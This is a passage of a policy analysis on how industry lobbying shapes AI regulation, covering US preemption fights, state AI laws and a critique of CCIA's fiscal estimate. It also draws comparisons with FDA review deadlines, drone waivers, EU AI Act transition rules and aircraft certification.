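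Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order puts pressure on states instead. According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money not needed for building networks from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to a package of child-safety bills, their third attempt to attach it to another measure.

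The June draft was a compromise between the parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, accepted binding duties for AI developers, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accepted preemption of state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that develop the most advanced models would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. States would have lost the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could have helped enforce them.

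*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that BSA and ITI supported the draft. The labour federation AFL-CIO and Public Citizen were among those that objected to its preemption clause, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

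The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and much of the dispute was about those two words. Bullock compares them with wording in existing statutes. "Relating to" would displace far more state law, while "expressly regulates", used in the federal law on spam email, displaces only laws that openly target the subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by presenting a rule on training models as a rule on selling them. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual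 abuse material, and possibly several states' child-safety rules for chatbots.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The summary names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, although those laws are already in force and the clause refers to "new" obligations.

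This version could also have left a gap between the end of state laws and the start of federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors, but agencies miss such deadlines about half the time. AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could do this with one clause delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force. Associations that mainly want uniform rules would lose little by accepting that clause, so their response would help show whether uniformity is their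 main goal.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that makes the federal rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might proceed without him. She could do so because Democrats had just won at least 259 House seats and a 56-to-44 Senate majority, starting in January 2027. In 18 months, the terms offered to industry had changed from a ban on state AI laws with no federal duties to federal duties that would leave stricter state laws in place.

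### Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against bias in AI systems that make decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably added pressure to replace the law, but legislators had already postponed it in 2025, before the Justice Department had its task force. Even the milder replacement might not have satisfied Congress, since Bullock lists it among the laws that the June draft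 would almost certainly have displaced.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

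The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

An association's letter failed in Connecticut and a White House letter appears to have worked in Utah, but party loyalty may explain much of the difference, since Utah's Senate leader belonged to the president's party and Connecticut's governor did not. The White House's opposition also matches what industry wanted from preemption, so it is hard to tell whether officials acted at industry's request or on their own convictions. In February the administration called the duties in Fiefia's bill unfixable, but by July much the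 same duties were in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill. Both bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Associations argue that 50 sets of rules would form a costly "patchwork". A company might have to build a different version of its product for each state, check each contract against local law and insure itself against lawsuits in the strictest state. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that these costs burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his example of a conflict was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data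 they may keep to do so. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, says that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI rules, though this figure doesn't measure what they spend. He also mentions a projection that one set of California rules on algorithms will cost businesses over half a billion dollars.

State lawmakers reply that the comparison is false. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the alternative to a patchwork is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law" rather than a coherent federal law. Fiefia, speaking on the same panel as Schruers, described the states as laboratories whose experiments Congress can copy. He objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest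 state protections and match them. He argued that states would have little reason to add to a strong enough federal law, and that courts could deal with any direct conflicts.

The patchwork argument is strongest for laws that affect many companies in different ways, such as rules on hiring, lending or chatbots, and weaker for frontier-safety laws. Bullock finds the transparency requirements of California, New York and Illinois substantially identical, and they apply to a few very large developers that can afford lawyers in three states. Yet the FRONTIER Act would mainly displace state frontier-safety rules and leave rules on the use of AI to the states, so a small business that uses AI to screen job applicants would gain almost nothing from it.

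A better reason for a federal frontier-safety law is that states lack the means to run a demanding one. In Illinois, audited companies will pay their own auditors, and the state law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules on auditors' competence or conflicts of interest. Bullock fears that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal department with experience of writing technical rules could license auditors and withdraw the licences of lax ones. This argument for federal duties applies equally well if they are a minimum that states may exceed.

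### Where the $600 billion comes from

CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, has twice estimated how much the federal government would save by preempting state AI laws. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, appeared while Congress was considering preemption for the defence bill. It concludes that preemption would save about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, enough to send every adult citizen $2,500. Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months earlier during the debate on the moratorium, gave an estimate less than half as large.

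| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Assumed rise in AI use due to preemption | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra economic output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

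Wagener estimates that preemption would save the government $39 billion on contracts over ten years. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and similar contractors in that time. If preemption leads 20 percent more of their staff to use AI, and AI makes each of them 15 percent more productive, productivity rises by 3 percent. Wagener gives no evidence for the 20 percent, and he assumes that competition would force contractors to pass on the whole saving.

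The tax revenue, more than nine-tenths of the total, has a more basic problem, which is that Wagener credits preemption with all of AI's projected growth. He takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the US economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. He adds this growth to the official economic forecast, labels the result GDP "with federal preemption" and counts 17.3 percent of the difference as tax. But *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), the source of the 1.5 percent, compares an economy with AI to one without it and does not include state laws in the calculation. Wagener's figure is therefore correct only if, without preemption, AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years. Wagener himself claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the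 ten years.

Arnon, whose study models generative AI, also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA thus attributes a larger fiscal benefit to preemption than its own source attributes to AI itself. Part of the difference is probably timing, since Wagener spreads the growth evenly over the ten years, while Arnon expects it to start slowly and peak in the early 2030s. Wagener also assumes that the government will tax the extra income at the usual average rate, which may not hold if AI shifts income away from wages. A Yale model described in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) shows little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI raises growth only slowly, whereas Wagener estimates a $47 billion increase that year.

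State laws also explain little of the change between May and November. In May, Wagener added the same $120 billion of output every year. In November, he let the yearly gain grow to $659 billion, which more than offset a more cautious growth forecast. Neither version measures how much any state law has slowed the use of AI.

Legislators need to know how much state laws would reduce the expected growth. Researchers could estimate this by comparing how quickly similar companies adopt AI in states with and without a particular law. If state laws reduced the expected growth by a tenth, Wagener's method would give $56 billion in tax rather than $561 billion. A full account would also subtract the harm that state laws prevent and the cost of complying with the federal standard.

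CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and the paper does not identify any two that conflict.

### The order on reviewing models before release

In spring 2026 the White House prepared an executive order on government review of powerful AI models before their release. An early version would have required companies to take part. By May, officials had made participation voluntary, with companies asked to submit models 90 days before release, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's former adviser on AI, had told officials he could accept it.

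Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited technology executives to the ceremony. He called off the signing after Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks argued that even a voluntary system could slow AI development. Unnamed people told Semafor that the three men succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. OpenAI had supported the order.

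On 2 June Trump signed a different version, in private and without notice. It suggests that companies give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, at most a third of the time that the May draft had proposed.

There is fairly good evidence that the calls delayed the order. The calls came just before the cancellation, several news organisations reported them, and Trump's public explanation, that the order "could have been a blocker", repeats the callers' argument. The evidence that the calls caused the shorter window is weaker, because no report describes anyone asking for 30 days and officials had been weakening the order before the calls.

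Neither Semafor nor Engadget mentions an industry association. An association would have found it hard to act, because the leading developers disagreed and its committees would have had to agree on a text first. A chief executive who can phone the president can make a personal argument on the day of the signing. The lobbying registers might not show such a call, because US law does not require people who spend only a small part of their time on lobbying to register as lobbyists. An official who relies on association letters and quarterly reports to work out where industry stands may therefore miss the conversation that decides the matter.

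### Members who want more than their association does

By mid-2026 some AI companies were asking for rules that associations were still resisting. OpenAI wanted mandatory review of models and called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on state laws instead of overriding them. It favoured starting from Illinois's law, which Anthropic also supported. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were "growing impatient" because states were moving faster than Congress. OpenAI was also promoting state legislation, reportedly with the White House's approval. A few weeks earlier, the industry association CCIA had asked Connecticut's governor for a veto.

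Self-interest is enough to explain why companies changed their position. When the government halted Anthropic's Fable model in June, it used export controls, with no procedure designed for the purpose. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had backed deregulation told Politico that such improvised measures did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and no other federal body could restrict a model on the same grounds. A company that has just lost access to its own market has good reason to accept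 audits in exchange for these limits on the government's power.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He argued that even an extra year or two would leave time to make the models safer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company and setting common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but stressed that companies also had to spread AI's benefits faster. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk also called for more government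 oversight, which Trump dismissed as a "conspiracy". Musk had helped to stop a voluntary review four months earlier.

The trade associations were slower to support the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill that Lori Trahan's office published in July, quoted nine organisations, none of them a trade association. BSA and ITI had supported the June draft, so their absence does not prove that they opposed the new bill. But the new bill narrowed preemption, the provision industry most wanted.

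At the conference on 1 December, Schruers accepted that AI needs more oversight, but he asked for a "harmonized national approach" and warned against unnecessary barriers to developing AI. He wanted lawmakers to define what auditors would measure and against which standard before requiring audits, and suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is a fair technical point, since an audit without a standard can become a formality, but it would delay mandatory audits until a standards committee had finished its work. In Europe, slow work on standards became the main argument for postponing the AI Act. Before the conference, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let independent evaluators into their companies.

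## Evidence on the pace of deployment relative to safety rules

Most requests from associations, from a drone deadline to a ban on state AI laws, can change how long people use a product before its maker has to meet a safety duty. This gap runs from the date the product reaches the public to the date the duty starts to apply to it. If a company launches a program on 1 March and has to test it for bias from 1 September, the gap is six months. If the duty already applies at launch, the gap is zero. Sometimes the gap has no end. Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX from the cockpit-alerting requirement, which will never apply to them unless the law changes again.

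An association can lengthen this period by getting its members' products to the public sooner or by getting the duty postponed. Even when the period stays at zero, lobbying can reduce protection by making officials hurry a review to meet a deadline. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, but hurried reviewers may miss something. Researchers can only estimate the effect of lobbying in each case, because they cannot observe what would have happened without it. The best estimates concern hurried reviews of medicines.

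### Deadlines for drug reviews

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted target dates. The target for a standard drug was 12 months from application, shortened to ten after 1997. The target for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, is six months.

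KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of new drugs by the target date, although no law requires it to. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. Most agencies face no comparable penalty for missing a statutory deadline.

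The targets come up for renewal every five years, Carpenter told Occupational Health & Safety in *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). The FDA negotiates them with drug industry associations before each renewal. In *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (2024), Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers count six renewals, the latest in September 2022, so the next is due in 2027.

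In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the article. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues covered a longer period and analyzed the timing of approvals separately from what happened to the drugs afterwards.

To study timing, the researchers used 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the approval rate in each month of review among drugs still waiting, adjusting for staff numbers and for the 50 largest companies. Under the six-month target, the rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. Approvals of standard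 drugs clustered in the twelfth month and then, after the target moved, in the tenth. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those the FDA approved in the month of the deadline or the month before with all the others. The researchers adjusted for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and priority status, the year, and the company's experience. The ranges in the table are based on the study's standard errors.

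| Later problem | Near-deadline approvals compared with others | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the strongest on a drug's label | Odds 3.27 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.92 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | About 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Maker stops selling a dosage form | Odds 1.54 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

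The estimated effect on withdrawals is large but imprecise, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs well away from their deadlines and two are later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate would then imply about 12 withdrawals among 100 similar drugs approved just before a deadline, with a range of three to 39.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, staff worried about rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before them.

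The drugs near the deadline might have had more problems anyway, because reviewers may finish easy applications early and need every available day for a drug with worrying data. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones, and many of the results held up. But the short list of characteristics used for matching cannot capture everything a reviewer sees in the clinical data.

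In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the last of whom had also taken part in the FDA's dispute over the 2008 article, reject the safety finding. They report several clear errors in the 2012 data and argue that the analysis leaves out obvious confounding factors. After cleaning the data and adding plausible factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Quoting the odds ratios without mentioning this challenge would be misleading. The null result does not prove that deadlines are harmless, though, because withdrawals are so rare that even a substantial effect could fail to reach significance. Their objection also does not extend to the bunching of approvals.

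Among 222 medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent for those approved near their review deadline, after adjustment for other characteristics. But medicines reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, so speed alone does not seem to be the danger. Very quick reviews may have been easy cases, while officials may have run out of time on reviews that ended just before the deadline.

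*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) examined whether the share of new drugs later withdrawn from the market changed over time in Canada, which introduced user fees in 1994. Of the 528 new drugs that the regulator approved from 1990 to 2009, 22 were later withdrawn, nearly all for safety reasons. The share stayed between 3.9 and 4.4 percent in every five-year period. The study did not examine how close each decision came to a target date, so it is a weak test of deadlines. It is evidence against the idea that charging companies for reviews lets many more dangerous drugs through.

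### What patients gained from faster reviews

The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after a further reform in 2012, according to Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, getting it to patients almost 17 months sooner prevents about 1,400 more. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, says overly strict approval also leads companies to develop fewer new drugs.

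This benefit depends on the drug being better than what patients already have. More than half of the new drugs that Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues studied went through special programmes that did not require proof of an advantage over existing treatments. AIDS activists had campaigned for faster approval, but Carpenter and colleagues quote one who later regretted helping to "unleash drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market". Carpenter and colleagues still accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, and Carpenter told Occupational Health & Safety that he was not calling for them to be abolished.

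The FDA might have achieved much of the speedup in drug reviews without target dates. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that disagree about what made reviews faster. In 2003 Carpenter and others found that every 100 additional staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, and that the government could have achieved nearly all of the improvement by moving money within the FDA. In 2004 Mary Olson credited the user-fee law with a 34 percent cut in average review time, on top of the effect of extra resources. An official asked to shorten a deadline could reasonably consider first how much adding reviewers would help, since that carries less risk of a rush at the end.

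None of this shows how much the drug industry's lobbying contributed. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies since 1990 that tested whether anything besides clinical evidence affects the FDA's approvals. Carpenter or Olson led eight of them, so agreement among those eight is weaker evidence than it looks. In Carpenter's work, drugs for diseases with wealthier patient groups and more press coverage got faster reviews, but larger or more politically active companies did not gain more than others from the user-fee law. This fits joint lobbying fairly well, since all of an association's members can support a faster timetable for everyone, but it fits equally well with Congress having acted mainly for patients.

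The drug studies are most relevant to AI proposals that would give reviewers a deadline, such as the SANDBOX Act, which would set one of 90 days. If the agencies published the date of every application and decision, anyone could see within a few years whether approvals cluster near the deadline and whether the products approved then cause more problems.

### Drones flying under waivers

Waivers let companies deploy drones while the general rule was delayed. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). This is a running total, so it can't be compared with the 657 waivers active in July 2025.

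Neither number measures the amount of flying, because a waiver may cover anything from a few power line inspections to thousands of deliveries. In the Dallas-Fort Worth area, companies already deliver packages beyond the pilot's sight, often under waivers, and work with federal agencies on a system for keeping their drones apart. The FAA has used data from these flights in its rulemaking.

The conditions of each waiver apply from the first flight, so all these flights lack protection only if nothing but the general rule counts. If the conditions count too, there is no time without coverage, and the remaining question is how good the conditions are.

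Most waivers rely on drones picking up the ADS-B signals of crewed aircraft. Officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to avoid other aircraft, partly because the GPS data behind the signals can drop out or be faked. This does not prove that the flights are dangerous, because the FAA may impose other safeguards, such as limits on where a drone may fly.

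A better method is probably years away. The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, and expects the first parts of such a system to work by about 2035. Drones would need new technology for this because they generally may not transmit on ADS-B, where large numbers of them could overload the frequency. GAO found that the agency had not decided who would do what, or by when. Its timetable for drone collision avoidance ran to 2030 but listed no milestones after 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and technical milestones, and the department agreed.

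FAA officials said they had used their limited resources on the drone rule and on waivers. If so, the campaign for quicker permission may have slowed work on the safety technology that much heavier drone traffic will need. But officials explaining a gap in their planning have a reason to blame limited resources, and GAO did not test what they would have done with more.

Drone associations argue that the late rule also held back safe flights. That may be true, but the number of flights lost cannot be estimated from the number of waivers, which excludes companies that never applied.

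### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring programs and other listed uses by 16 months, but Article 111, which covers products already on the market, will exempt some systems for much longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

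Suppose a company sells private employers a program that ranks job applicants. Its duties depend on the launch date:

| Launch | Original timetable | Amended timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Exempt unless significantly changed from 2 August 2026 | Exempt unless significantly changed from 2 December 2027 |
| 1 September 2026 | Covered from the first day | No duties for 15 months, then exempt unless significantly changed |
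| 1 January 2028 | Covered from the first day | Covered from the first day |

The company that launches on 1 September 2026 gains the most. The duties begin 15 months later, in December 2027, and even then the company does not have to comply if the program is the same. It would go 33 months without the duties if it redesigned the program in June 2029, and would never have to comply if it never redesigned it. A version designed for city governments would have to comply by August 2030, after 47 months.

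The number of people affected matters as much as the number of months. If the program ranks 10,000 applicants a month, it will have ranked 150,000 by December 2027. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still protect these applicants. But the provider does not have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight, so applicants who suspect bias will find it harder to prove.

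Legislators could have postponed the duties without creating this exemption. Article 111 originally protected only systems launched before 2 August 2026. If they had kept that date, a system launched in September 2026 would have come under the duties in December 2027 whether or not it had changed. Instead, they moved both dates, which turned a temporary delay into a lasting exemption for systems launched over a 16-month period. It is therefore worth checking whether a request to postpone a duty also moves the cut-off for existing products.

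A firm that plans to launch in January 2028 could avoid the duties by launching before the cut-off, in November 2027. Delaying the duties may therefore bring products to the public sooner, perhaps before they are ready. After launching, the firm has a reason to avoid any major redesign, even one that would make the ranking fairer.

These incentives may be weak. Software companies update their products constantly, and one that stops will lose customers. Large employers may also insist on a program that meets the Act. Much will depend on which changes authorities consider significant.

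The duties on general-purpose AI models kept their original start date, so the developer of a language model used in a hiring program may have duties while the program's maker has none. This gives job applicants little protection, because the model's developer does not have to check how a customer's program ranks them.

### How researchers could isolate the effect of lobbying

No study seems to have isolated how associations' lobbying affects when AI products are released or when the duties that apply to them take effect. Researchers who study drugs can use FDA records of when a company applied and when the agency decided. Most AI developers do not have to apply for approval, so a researcher would first have to compile launch dates.

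US state laws probably offer the best material. Many states legislate on similar subjects, one bill often contains several duties, and its successive versions are public. A study could proceed as follows:

1. For each duty in each bill, record the start date in the first version and in the final law.
2. From dated letters and testimony, record which duties an association asked to postpone and by how much, including the requests that failed.
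3. Compare the change in those start dates with the change for other duties in the same bill, which had the same sponsor, governor and political climate.
4. Find the launch dates of the products that each duty covers and calculate the time without coverage.

Suppose a bill's audit requirement is delayed by 12 months after an industry association asks for a delay, while an uncontested requirement to notify customers is delayed by three months. The nine-month difference would be a first estimate of the association's effect.

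That estimate is too high if associations mainly ask for more time where compliance really takes longer, since legislators might have postponed the audits anyway. Researchers could partly correct for this by recording whether the necessary standards and guidance were ready. A better method would be to study events that change an association's access but not how hard the rule is to follow, such as the sudden resignation of a committee chair who knew the association's lobbyist well. If similar requests succeed less often after such events, access probably matters.

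In the EU, researchers could look for the kind of bunching that Carpenter found at the FDA. They would count monthly launches of hiring and credit-scoring programs around 2 December 2027 and compare them with launches of business software that the high-risk list does not cover. A jump in November among the listed programs alone would suggest that companies had timed their launches to avoid the duties. This would measure the effect of the date but not the effect of the lobbying behind it.

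Harm would take longer to measure. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved under a faster procedure between 2011 and 2020. Later, 36 of them needed some safety action, usually a new warning, and the first came a median of 2.2 years after approval. In Lexchin's study, the drugs that came off the Canadian market had been on it for a median of about three and a half years. People may discover faults in a hiring program sooner, or may never discover them if rejected applicants do not know that a program ranked them. A researcher who counted the harm in December 2027, at the end of the 15 months, would probably miss much of it.

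## Aircraft certification and AI evaluation compared

FAA engineers usually know which tests an aircraft must pass even before they see its design. Similarly, officials who have to hurry a drug review at least have clinical trials to read. Suitable tests often do not exist for the most advanced AI models, although legislators who want deadlines for reviewing AI models tend to assume that they do. A deadline that works tolerably well in aviation may therefore have a different effect in AI.

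### How an airliner gets its type certificate

A manufacturer starts by applying to the FAA for a type certificate. The standards in force on the date of application normally govern the whole project, so neither the FAA nor the manufacturer can easily change them partway through. An application for a large aeroplane is valid for five years, and a company that takes longer may have to meet newer standards.

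The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these requirements come from Part 25, the general standards for large aeroplanes. If a feature is too new for Part 25 to cover, the FAA writes a special condition for it. The two sides also agree on a means of compliance for each requirement, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight test.

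Many aircraft certification tests have precise pass marks. The structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. In a 2006 test, Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load. The company then strengthened the design.

A prototype can fly only under a separate experimental certificate, which limits where it may go and who may be on board. The manufacturer's pilots test it first, and FAA pilots join once the agency accepts the early results. The FAA issues the type certificate when the manufacturer has shown that the design meets every requirement.

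To build the aircraft in quantity, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that its factory can reliably reproduce the approved design. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate. Once the fleet is in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures to the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no part in certification, investigates accidents. If the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same design may share, it can order repairs or ground them all.

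The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a new version of an existing type takes three to five. Much of that time is spent on tests that engineers at the FAA and the manufacturer already know how to run. Aircraft makers' associations ask for more certification staff or firm deadlines, which can plausibly shorten such work.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

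Part 25 is strictest about catastrophic failures, those that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. They must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours. Part 25 also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

Regulators derived the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from the accident record. Airliners had once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways. Keeping the total at one per ten million hours meant that each type of failure could happen at most once per billion hours. The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, so the target is a rule of thumb.

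No manufacturer can test for this directly. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take roughly three billion flight hours without a failure, and a single aeroplane would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to complete one billion. Engineers therefore measure how often the components fail and calculate the overall failure rate from those measurements.

Suppose a flight-control computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and an aircraft carries three of them, any one of which can fly it. If the computers fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is one in a trillion. But suppose one failure in 1,000 comes from something they share, such as a cooling fan, and stops all three. That would happen about once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the acceptable rate of once in a billion hours. Safety engineers therefore spend much of their time looking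 for common causes of failure, and may run cables along different sides of the aircraft so that one fire cannot cut them all.

These calculations can be badly wrong when the technology is new. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries failed before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the fleet in January 2013. The agency had written special conditions for those batteries in 2007 because Part 25 did not cover them. Aviation regulators sometimes have to approve features that nobody fully knows how to test, but there are usually only a few of them in an otherwise familiar design.

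### Why aviation treats software differently

Three copies of the same program do not fail independently, because an input that exposes a mistake in one will expose it in all of them. Software also does not wear out, so engineers have no failure rate to measure and put into the calculation.

Aviation authorities therefore look at how the manufacturer developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and shares with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It has five levels, depending on how much harm an error could do. At Level A, where an error could be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of these, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

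Developers have to trace every piece of code to a written requirement and test every requirement. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if an alarm should sound only when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, they need at least three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

The certification process for aircraft software does not produce a probability of failure. Engineers trust it mainly because software developed this way has a good record in service. The process also cannot correct a bad requirement. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX, for example, largely did what Boeing had specified. Aviation regulators do not require proof that software has only a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, though some people want AI developers to provide such proof because they believe aircraft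 makers do.

### The release of two frontier models

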